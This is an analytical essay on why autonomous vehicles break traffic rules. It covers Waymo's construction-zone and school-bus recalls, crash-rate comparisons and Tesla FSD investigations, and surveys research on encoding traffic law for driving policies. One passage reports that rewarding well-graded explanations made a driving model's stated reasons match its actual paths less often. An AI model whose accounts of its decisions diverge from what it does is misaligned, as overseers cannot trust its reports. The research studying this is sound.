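On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had added measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

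The recall filing that followed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles. It attributes the defect to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" not recognising the construction zone. It does not name the other dangers, but they might have been stopped traffic, debris or a vehicle cutting in, which are normally good reasons to change lanes.

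"And/or" leaves open which of the two happened in the Bay Area. It may also reflect that the two are hard to tell apart, because recognition in a learned system is usually a matter of degree. Suppose a car estimates a 20% chance that the lane beside it is closed. The penalty is 10 for entering a closed lane and 5 for staying behind the hazard in its own lane. Moving over has an expected penalty of 2, so the car goes between the cones. One engineer could call this poor recognition, because the car should have been surer that the lane was closed, while another could call it poor ranking, because a 20% chance of driving into a work crew should have been enough to keep the car out.

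Both could fix this scene, as the table shows. It also shows where one fix alone would fall short.

| Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Penalty for entering a closed lane | Expected penalty for moving over | Choice (staying costs 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | Moves over |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | Stays |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | Stays |
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | Moves over |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | Moves over |

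A car will stay out of a construction zone only if it recognises the cones and the penalty for entering is high enough. As part of its remedy, Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better and give them more priority over other freeway hazards. The new software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo introduced procedures to keep cars out of planned construction zones and to give remote staff more scope to help a car that gets into one.

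Slowing down is the part of the car's response that most closely matches the purpose of the closure. Braking firmly, at 6 m/s², a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 10 metres from 25 mph. A sudden drop to 25 mph would be dangerous on an open freeway, but inside a closed lane there is little traffic behind the car and there may be people on foot ahead. The engineers who wrote this response evidently had the workers in mind, but the car needs only an estimate of whether it is in a construction zone.

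### Back into closed lanes

Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software. In the autumn the cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers reports that the documents for a new recall, filed on 19 November, list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Claims Journal, Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and said there were no injuries or collisions.

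Three of those incidents seem to have happened at a single closure. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026) near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers, vehicles and equipment, despite earlier corrective action. It also cited the attempt to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. The ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A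 Series Of Incidents* that Waymo went further than the order and stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Did not recognise a ramp closure sign |
| 19 April | 5 | Did not recognise ramp closure signs |
| 18 May | 7 | Wrong priority, zone not recognised, or both |
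| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered and kept driving in a closed lane, in unusual circumstances |
| 9 November | 3 | The same |

If the three cars on Route 101 are among the eight, as their date suggests, 18 of the 24 entries happened on just four days. Such clustering is expected in a fleet that runs the same software, because a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. The 24 entries therefore represent far fewer than 24 independent failures, and a few awkward closures could account for most of them. The clustering also means that a warning from the first car could have stopped several of the others, whatever the cause.

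It is hard to tell from these dates how well the June fix worked. There were 13 entries in the five and a half weeks before it and 11 in about the same length of time in the autumn. The problem looks about as bad, but the fleet had grown, and we don't know how many closures the cars passed correctly in either period. The new recall covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth, so some of the autumn entries may have involved cars outside the earlier recall. The gap between late June and October could mean that the fix worked until a later release undid it, or only that Waymo started counting in October.

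### Whether the purpose would have settled the ranking

Cars should let school buses continue their routes, and they should keep away from hazards on a freeway. In the school bus cases and some of the freeway cases, the problem came from ranking these aims above a rule that protects people who may be out of sight. A policy that represented those people would have had a reason to put that rule first, even if no engineer had foreseen the conflict.

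A policy that scores only visible hazards would rate an empty, coned-off lane as safe, just as it would the empty road beyond the patrol cars on Interstate 280. If the policy also represented why the lane is empty, it would still account for possible workers out of sight.

The usual alternative is a corrected priority list, which seems to work just as well for the school bus. The rule "Stay still while the lamps flash or the arm is out, whoever is waiting" is short, easy to test and close to the law, and no prediction of what the bus will do can override it. The original failure also supports using such a list. To serve another purpose, letting buses move freely, the cars broke a clear legal duty because of a bad prediction. A policy with more freedom to weigh purposes against one another would have more chances to make that kind of mistake.

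Lists become harder to write as they grow. A list of 20 considerations has 190 pairs to rank, and the right order for a pair can depend on the scene. A car should make room for a city bus pulling out from its stop, but should stay stopped for a school bus with its arm extended. An absolute ban on entering coned-off lanes would also be wrong in an emergency. If a truck is about to hit the car from behind and the closed lane is visibly empty for some distance ahead, a brief swerve between the cones is probably the safest choice, but continuing along the closed lane at 65 mph is not. A policy that represented the risk to workers could distinguish the swerve from the continued driving, whereas a list would need a separate exception for the swerve.

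Better recognition would have been enough in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognize the closure signs. Neither a list of rules nor knowing their purpose can help much if the car has not recognized that the ramp is closed. But recognition is not always enough. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a separate recall from May 2026, a Waymo on a faster road could detect a flooded lane it might not be able to cross and slow down without stopping.

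The repeated violations are consistent with the view that Waymo's cars lack a general representation of why these rules exist, and that each recall fixes one way of breaking them, but other explanations fit about as well. Construction zones vary widely in appearance, so the cars could keep breaking the rules there simply because they fail to recognize new layouts. The January violation in Austin began with a human error. Waymo's filings describe the causes in a sentence or two, and NHTSA is now investigating what caused most of the later school bus incidents. If it finds that cars were still moving off to clear the way, the new ranking was incomplete, but if the cars had misread the lamps or received wrong answers, the ranking may have worked as intended.

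Waymo could separate these explanations in simulation by changing one part of a scene at a time. A car that drives between the cones only when there is a hazard in its own lane has probably detected the closure but given it too little weight. A car that also does so when its lane is clear has probably not recognised the closure. To test whether the policy represents the closure's purpose, engineers could keep the cones and the hazard the same and vary the evidence that people are at work, such as a parked truck with its lights on or a portable floodlight. When there is more such evidence, a policy that represents workers should enter less readily, and drive more slowly if it has to enter, even before anyone on foot is visible. As with the open bus door, the policy might only have learned to slow down near floodlights. That explanation would be less likely if it responded the same way to a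 wide range of evidence, including kinds that were absent from training.

Restricting where and when the cars drive doesn't require them to understand why traffic rules exist. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, according to Education Week. That would have immediately kept the cars away from most loading school buses, with the loss of a few hours' service a day. On freeways, Waymo accepted a much larger restriction, which completely protects road crews from its cars while it lasts.

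## What deployment records can and cannot show

Waymo's robotaxis have passed school buses and driven into closed lanes, yet they crash far less often than human drivers. Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area through June 2026. The robotaxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. This is possible because a crash rate does not measure how well a policy follows any particular rule.

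### How Waymo makes the comparison

The figure for human drivers comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, so the comparison doesn't show how they handle closed freeway lanes or police traffic breaks. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in its car.

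Waymo adjusts the human benchmark in two ways. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo scales the recorded number up. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. Without the correction for under-reporting, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. But the result does not depend heavily on that correction, because crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and Waymo does not adjust those for under-reporting.

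Chance is a small source of error here. The rates correspond to about 182 injury crashes, compared with the 1,023 the benchmark predicts. Random variation in the 182 would put the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%. The cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with a predicted 58. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

Differences in driving conditions are harder to rule out. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, for example, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents actual human driving rather than careful driving. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A safe record on those roads is weak evidence of how a policy would drive when a sign is missing from both the street and the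 map.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor incidents from the robotaxi figures rather than scaling up the human figures, because companies had to report even a light scrape. They read descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 159 they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles.

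On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (95% confidence interval: 60–75%). The table compares the two analyses on injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Robotaxis (Waymo) | Humans (Waymo) | Reduction | Robotaxis (Teoh) | Humans (Teoh) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |
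| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% |

Waymo's benchmark crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times the one Teoh and colleagues used. Under-reporting explains only part of the difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use. An 80-odd per cent reduction in crashes is therefore less precise than it looks, but the reduction is large by both methods.

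The 2021–2024 study also has weaknesses. Its total for injury crashes is based on 14 Waymo crashes, and deciding which incidents people would report is subjective. Teoh and colleagues note that 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. The study is not fully independent because Waymo supplied the mileage. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but warns that the current reporting system could not monitor a large expansion.

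### Breaking a rule without crashing

Some of Waymo's largest crash reductions are at junctions, where many traffic rules apply. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles crossing or turning there, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. Cars that regularly ignored red lights could hardly have achieved this, so the figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars handle ordinary junctions well. However, the crash count is the same whether a car avoids a crash by obeying the priority rule or by braking for whoever is coming. The Tartu policy, for example, avoided collisions at junctions without using the stop lines. A car that is good at avoiding collisions can therefore break a rule without affecting the crash count, but only while the people at risk are in view.

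Rare situations also have little effect on an average. Suppose Waymo's cars had injured ten children in separate crashes while passing school buses. That would have been a national scandal, but total injury crashes would have risen only from 182 to 192, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Narrower categories are more sensitive. Waymo's cars had 7 pedestrian injury crashes against a predicted 93, and ten more would have cut the reduction from 93% to 82%, which would still look excellent.

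The company also combines all its software releases in one overall crash rate. The release that led to the first school bus recall was in wide use for about nine weeks. At two million miles a week, that is about 18 million miles, or 7% of the total. Even a sharp rise in crashes over those weeks would have been hard to detect in the overall rate.

Most violations cause no crash. By January 2026, school officials in Austin and Atlanta had counted about 30 illegal passes of school buses. If none led to a collision, the risk per pass could still be almost one in ten at the usual 95% confidence level, so the lack of collisions is little reassurance when one could injure or kill a child.

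The benchmark comparison leaves out some harm. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its own vehicle. If a driver swerves around a robotaxi stranded at a dark traffic signal and hits a third car, that crash isn't counted. The comparison also omits any harm caused when a stranded robotaxi delays an ambulance.

### Human drivers break rules too

Neither Waymo nor Teoh and colleagues compare violations that end without a crash, although human drivers commit many of them. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus as the Waymo. Human drivers also run red lights. After Yan and colleagues repaired the Waymo recordings they used, 2.9% of cars still appeared to run a red light, though some of these cases were probably labelling errors.

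A fair comparison between Waymos and human drivers needs the number of violations per opportunity to break the rule. Austin's schools had recorded 23 violations by Waymos by January 2026. That means the cars passed almost one in twenty loading buses if they had met 500 by then, but about one in 900 if they had met 20,000. A total for human drivers has the same problem, and it would be much larger simply because there are far more of them. The cameras on Austin's buses record both Waymos and human drivers passing, so the district could calculate both rates if someone also counted the vehicles that stopped.

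Waymo is probably in the best position to produce a human baseline for dark traffic signals. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them during the San Francisco blackout, and their sensors would have recorded other drivers at the same junctions. The company could work out how many of those drivers stopped, how often they went out of turn and how long they held up the queue. Its own cars might do better on the first two measures and worse on the third.

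Even a favourable comparison with human drivers would not settle whether a driving policy is brittle. People who pass a stopped school bus are often distracted or in a hurry, and different people do it on different days. But a scene that causes one robotaxi to pass a bus may cause the whole fleet to do the same. Robotaxis and human drivers can therefore have the same violation rate but pose different risks at a particular bus stop.

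### Tesla's supervised software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras and lacks the lidar that Waymo uses. Its supervised version requires a driver who watches the road and can take over. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. The agency had 58 reports, 14 of which described crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed.

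Many of the reports concerned red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with other vehicles. In at least some incidents, the car had come to a complete stop first. In other reports, cars moved into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines, tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs, or went straight on from a lane marked for turning.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. A fault that recurs in one place could come from an oddly placed signal, a map error or a neighbouring lane that gets its green light first, so it is weaker evidence that the software fails to understand red lights in general.

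In a letter asking Tesla for data, NHTSA (2025) reported that the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by 3 December. The investigation had been in the news by then, so owners may have become more likely to complain even if the cars drove no worse. NHTSA requested the number of miles driven with FSD switched on, which is needed to calculate a complaint rate. It extended the deadline for that mileage to 23 February (NHTSA, 2026) and later gave Tesla until 13 April to describe changes it had made to the software (NHTSA, 2026). Neither extension includes a finding on whether FSD is defective.

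According to Electrek, the traffic-law investigation was one of three federal inquiries into FSD in March 2026. The other two concerned driving in poor visibility and Tesla's reporting of crashes. The traffic-law inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation. By March, NHTSA had upgraded the visibility inquiry from that stage to an engineering analysis.

*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a later crash in which a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. It also reports that Tesla's data confirm the car's driver assistance was on, but it is unclear whether that was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. NHTSA's letter lists traffic-light and stop-sign control as part of FSD. If the driver was using Autopilot, the system may not have been meant to respond to the sign, in which case the crash would reveal nothing about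 how a policy represents stop signs.

### What a supervising driver hides

When a person supervises the software, the crash record measures their combined performance. Suppose the software starts to run a red light once every 10,000 miles and the driver stops it 95% of the time. The car then runs a red light once every 200,000 miles, but would do so 20 times as often without the driver.

The combined rate can also stay the same while the software and its drivers change. If an update halves the software's errors, but drivers come to trust it and catch only 90% of the remaining errors, the car still runs a red light once every 200,000 miles. This is a realistic worry, since IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Alert drivers can also make poor software look good.

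Some errors are harder for a driver to catch than others. The driver gets some warning when a car approaches a red light too fast, but almost none when it stops properly and then pulls away while the light is still red, because the driver has just seen it do the right thing. NHTSA is therefore examining whether some of FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave the driver no real chance to supervise.

Tesla could learn more about the software from the moments when drivers took over than from crashes. But drivers also take over when nothing is wrong, perhaps because they are nervous or want a different route. To find the software's errors, engineers would have to simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

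Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and many may avoid it in heavy rain or at awkward junctions. Comparing its crash rate with an average for all driving would then make the software look safer than it is. Citing a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics.

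Tesla's driverless taxis have no supervising driver, so their mistakes are easier to attribute. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accused the taxis of speeding in active school zones. The agency put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the same review. The petition's claim is still an allegation. Even if it is correct, a car could speed near a school because it missed the sign, had the wrong hours for the lower limit or matched the speed of surrounding traffic.

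### From an incident to its cause

Companies write recall reports to identify a defect and its remedy, and rarely specify whether the part that failed was learned or hand-written. Waymo's first school bus recall involved how the software predicted what the bus would do and how it ranked priorities. The prediction probably came from a trained network. The ranking might have been a rule an engineer wrote, a weight in a reward function, or a habit learned from drivers who make way for buses.

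If an engineer wrote the ranking, the failure shows that the engineer overlooked a conflict, and the learned parts of the system may have represented the danger to children well. If the system copied the ranking from human drivers, the failure is a much better example of a policy that learned a cue without the reason behind it. The recall report is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot show by itself that a learned policy lacked causal understanding.

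Investigations of FSD have a similar problem. NHTSA's inquiry covers every version labelled Beta or Supervised, so two cars that made the same mistake may have been running quite different software. The agency has asked Tesla which version was installed in each case.

Incident reports also contain only the cases where something went wrong, and a large enough fleet will produce some of those even if its policy is very good. A car that waited behind a school bus with a broken stop arm would provide some of the best evidence that its policy does not depend on the arm, but it would not appear in the reports.

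Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how often cars encountered a condition as well as how often they failed. According to the recall filings, Waymo's cars entered closed ramps or lanes 24 times in 2026. Their failure rate would be 1% if they encountered 2,400 closures, but 0.01% if they encountered 240,000. Companies could publish the number of encounters with each unusual condition, including dark signals, police directing traffic and buses with faulty arms. A policy that fails at 0.01% of ordinary closures and 20% of closures with an unfamiliar layout is brittle, but its overall failure rate would not show that.

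Teoh and colleagues propose several improvements to federal reporting, including one main record per crash, less redaction and compulsory mileage figures by month and place. These changes would make crash comparisons faster and extend them to companies other than Waymo. They would not cover violations that don't cause a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus.

Investigators also need to know which component failed. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include what the software detected, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map and what the car planned to do. If the car detected a red light correctly and still planned to drive on, better cameras would not have helped. NHTSA also asked Tesla to identify the failure mechanism and assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.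 Much of this may never become public, because Tesla can request confidential treatment for its answers.

A complete log can show that a learned planner decided to go, but not what that decision depended on. To find that out, engineers would have to replay the scene in simulation and change one element at a time. The table applies this method to a car that stops at a red light and then drives into the junction.

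| Possible reason for moving | Change in the replay | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It used the green light for the next lane | Turn that light red | The car stays |
| It copied a car moving beside it | Hold that car still | The car stays |
| The map linked its lane to the wrong signal | Correct the map | The car stays |
| It treats a red light like a stop sign | Make all three changes at once | The car still goes |

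The first two results would suggest causal confusion, and the third would point to the map. The fourth would suggest that the policy has the wrong rule, though a cue that nobody changed could also produce it. Engineers could test whether the policy represents the danger by varying the evidence of hidden cross traffic, much as they could vary the evidence of workers in a closed lane.

Companies already have many of the tools they need to test what their driving software relies on. Waymo describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This tested whether the software would have crashed. Engineers could use the same reconstructions to find out what it relies on by keeping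 the software in place and removing a sign or switching off a signal.

Outside researchers cannot run these tests without the company's software, but a regulator could ask for them. NHTSA's letter requires Tesla to hand over any simulations it has run or plans to run that relate to the violations, but does not require it to run particular ones.

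## Giving a policy the rules or the reasons for them

If a replay shows that a car ran a red light because it copied the car beside it, engineers have to add what the policy didn't learn from imitation. They can check each planned path against the law, reward lawful driving in training, teach the policy traffic law as text, or train it to give reasons for its decisions. Checks and rewards supply only the rules, whereas text and stated reasons could also supply their purposes. The evidence that these purposes affect how the car drives is mixed.

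### From a statute to a formula

A computer can check a path only against a precise condition, and traffic law rarely provides one. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". They rewrote the rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating which conditions must always hold and in what order things must happen, and tested the formal rules on a public dataset. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, chosen because it can also express time limits.

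California's school bus statute shows what the translation involves. An engineer might start with four conditions:

- *B*: a school bus within 30 metres, ahead of the car or beside it, has stopped to load or unload children
- *S*: the bus's signals are on
- *D*: the car is on the other roadway of a divided or multi-lane highway
- *P*: the car is passing the bus

With *v* for the car's speed, the duty to stop becomes

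G[(*B* ∧ *S* ∧ ¬*D*) → (¬*P* ∧ F≤6(*v* = 0 W ¬*S*))].

G means "at every moment", F≤6 "at some moment in the next six seconds" and W "until". Whenever the duty applies, the car must not pass the bus, and it must stop within six seconds and stay stopped until the signals end. Without ¬*P*, a car could drive past the bus, stop on the far side and still comply.

The engineer chose the 30 metres and the six seconds. The engineer also has to decide whether *S* is true when the lamps flash but the arm has jammed, because the statute does not settle that case.

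A filter can test a learned planner's proposed paths and discard any that violate the formula. *TR2MTL* lists other uses, such as monitoring a car's driving and calculating which positions it can lawfully reach.

The formula omits an exception. If a firefighter orders the car past the bus to clear the street, California drivers must obey, but the filter would reject every path past the bus. A condition for such orders is easy to write, but the car would then have to recognise who is entitled to give them.

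The formula has a different gap when a bus's lamps and arm are broken. *S* is then false, so the formula is true whatever the car does, and a monitor would report full compliance even as the car drove past children. An engineer who thought of this case could use the rule's purpose to add a condition for an open door, but the car would still have only a longer rule.

Rules can also conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton (a diagram of states with clocks) and running several together to find conflicts before a car encounters them. A ranked rulebook settles conflicts by priority. The planner scores how much each path violates each rule, then compares paths on the highest-ranked rule first, using lower rules only to break ties.

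A strict ranking of rules can leave a car stuck. Suppose a broken-down truck blocks the car's lane beside a solid line, and the rulebook ranks not crossing the line above making progress. Waiting doesn't break the higher rule, so the car waits for as long as the truck is there. Swapping the two rules would let the car cross solid lines just to save a few seconds behind a cyclist. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes layered exceptions that solve this case with an exception for stalled vehicles, but someone has to think of each exception.

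Constraints work well for duties that engineers can state and cars can detect. They also produce good training examples. PlanT 2.0 obeyed far more signs after it was trained to imitate planners with hand-written constraints.

### Rewarding the Highway Code

Unlike a filter, a reward changes what the policy learns. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language-action model, which turns images and text into driving actions, to imitate an automated expert in the CARLA simulator. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its compliance with three parts of the UK Highway Code.

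The speed rule caps the car's speed at the lowest of several limits, set by the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. The distance rule multiplies the normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors, such as one for a wet road. The priority rule requires the car to slow for pedestrians, and in some places cyclists, in a fixed list of situations.

For each camera image, a separate model whose weights stay fixed fills in a list of true-or-false statements, such as whether the road is wet. A logic program uses these to work out which rules apply. The policy proposes four actions, a simple motion model predicts the result of each one, and every applicable rule scores the result +1 or −1. The reward for an action *a* is

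*R* = (average rule score) + 0.05 × (share of applicable rules satisfied) − ‖*a* − *a*\*‖²,

where *a*\* is the expert's action. If three rules apply and the action breaks one, the first two terms come to about 0.37, compared with 1.05 if it breaks none.

On about 3,600 images held back from training, the overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6% with the best of three training methods. The priority rule improved most, from −1 to +1 on a scale where −1 means the rule was broken every time it applied and +1 means it was never broken. The speed rule went from 0.92 to 1.00 and the distance rule from 0.75 to 0.80. After imitation alone, the policy had never slowed as required when it had to give way. It also kept to a safe speed in only 43.6% of icy scenes, which Dagda and colleagues attribute to an expert that did not always follow the rules. Training with rewards raised that to 100%.

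They then retrained the policy with each rule left out of the reward in turn. The table gives the resulting violation rates.

| Rules in the reward | Priority violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| No priority rule | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| No speed rule | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| No distance rule | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. Their results for the distance rule fit that conclusion, but their results for the priority rule don't. Priority violations rose almost as much when they removed the speed rule as when they removed the priority rule itself. Removing the speed rule gives the priority rule more weight in the average, so priority violations should have fallen, if anything.

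A general habit of braking might explain this, because all three rules tend to reward slowing down. The best-performing policy braked in 38.7% of its straight driving, compared with about 30% for the other two methods. The priority check tests whether the car starts to slow as required, so a policy that braked more often would pass more often, even if it had not learned who has priority.

The same checks trained and graded the policy, and it never had to drive. If the fixed model misses a pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply, so the policy loses no reward and the test records no violation. The results also don't show whether the policy would find a loophole, as the Tartu policy did when it drove round a red line.

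Encoding the rules lost some of their purpose. The Highway Code bases its priority rules on the principle that those who can do the most harm bear the greatest responsibility for reducing danger, but the encoded version keeps only the list of situations. At a crossing with traffic lights, it applies only when the car's light is red, so it doesn't apply when the light is out, even though a pedestrian on the crossing is in just as much danger. The distance rule comes closer to expressing a purpose, because it calculates the gap from the car's stopping distance. It was also the rule the policy learned least well.

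### Passing the theory test

*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) introduces DriveQA, a test of traffic law for language models, similar to the knowledge test that human learners take. Its 26,000 text questions are based on the official handbooks of all 50 American states and Washington, D.C. Another 448,000 questions are about images, which cover 220 kinds of sign and the right of way at junctions.

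GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 92% of the text questions correctly when it could consult handbook extracts and reason step by step. On a harder set, it scored 79%. It also recognised about 94% of the signs in simulated images. But when it had to judge from an image which vehicle had the right of way, it was correct only 51–60% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. The model could evidently answer text questions about many rules that it could not apply to a scene.

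Training on the questions helped smaller models a great deal. The open model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61% to 88% on the text questions, and a model with two billion parameters reached 74–87% on the junction images.

The effect on driving was much smaller. Wei and colleagues asked two models to predict a car's path in the nuScenes recordings before and after training on DriveQA. The average error fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres for one model and from 2.98 to 2.91 metres for the other. Wei and colleagues describe the recordings as mostly uneventful, with few signs, so the gain probably did not come from better knowledge of traffic law. It may have come from practice with street images.

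In a second test, a model had to choose the right driving actions for more varied real scenes. Training on DriveQA alone lowered its score from 0.55 to 0.41 out of 1. When the model also trained on examples of the task, DriveQA raised its score slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73. Legal knowledge seems to help only after a model has learned to turn a scene into an action.

DriveQA states traffic rules in text, and because every text question comes with an explanation of its answer, it can also give the reasons for some of them. Driver handbooks often include such reasons. California's, for example, explains that a car stopped at a crosswalk may be hiding a pedestrian. A policy could learn that sentence perfectly and still overtake the stopped car, because nothing in the training connects the sentence to the path the policy plans.

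### Training a car to give reasons

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA tries to connect reasons to actions by training a driving model to write a short reason before it plans a path. A decoder then generates the path from both the camera images and the text. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA argues that a model must reason safely about cause and effect in situations outside its training experience.

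The reasons come from 700,000 labelled video segments. When a driver reacts to an event, the labelled moment is usually half a second before the car changes its behaviour. Annotators first watch the two seconds before that moment and list whatever might affect the decision. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list and write a sentence linking it to its causes. This order prevents them from citing a cause that had not happened yet. People label or verify about a tenth of the data, and a language model labels the rest in a similar way.

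These labels deal directly with causal confusion, but they mostly name cues and visible hazards. *Alpamayo-R1* fairly criticises earlier datasets for superficial explanations such as "due to traffic rules", because the phrase doesn't identify anything in the scene. Its own guidelines give priority to immediate causes, so if a car stops in a queue at a red light, the label should cite the stopped car ahead instead of the light. That accurately explains why the driver braked, but a policy that relied too heavily on this cue would follow the car ahead through a red light.

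A label can also cite a school bus's stop arm or a child at the kerb. Annotators may list only what the video shows, so the label has no obvious place for a child hidden behind the bus.

NVIDIA's main experiment trained copies of one model on the same clips with and without reasons, which is close to the comparison this question needs. On difficult scenes, minADE (the average error of the closest predicted path) was 0.994 metres for the copy trained on paths alone, 0.928 metres for the copy also trained to name the manoeuvre, and 0.868 metres for the copy trained with full reasons. Training with full reasons therefore reduced the error by about 12%, but naming the manoeuvre was enough to achieve roughly half of that reduction.

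NVIDIA also let the models drive in 75 simulated scenes. The model with reasons left the road in 11% of them, and the model without reasons in 17%. Close encounters with other road users occurred in 3% and 4% of scenes, respectively, but the margins of error overlap. Both models drove nearly the same distance between events that were the car's fault. The difficult scenes included construction sites and busy junctions, which are rare enough to be a useful test, but NVIDIA did not remove signs or switch off signals.

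A further stage of reinforcement learning tested how well the driving matched the stated reasons. Another AI model graded the reasons, and rewarding good grades raised the average from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the share of cases in which the path matched the stated reason fell from 62% to 53%, and the path error grew slightly. Adding a reward for consistency raised that share to 85% and made the paths more accurate.

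### Whether the reason moves the car

A reason that matches the path did not necessarily cause it, since both could come from the same camera images. To find out, researchers have to change the reason's text while keeping the scene the same.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasons given by four models so that each called for a different manoeuvre, then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Two models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to having the text removed or replaced with dots than to most changes in its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1 with more reinforcement learning, did respond to meaning. A rewritten decision moved its path about 19% as much as blanking its cameras did, which shifted the end of the path by about two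 metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

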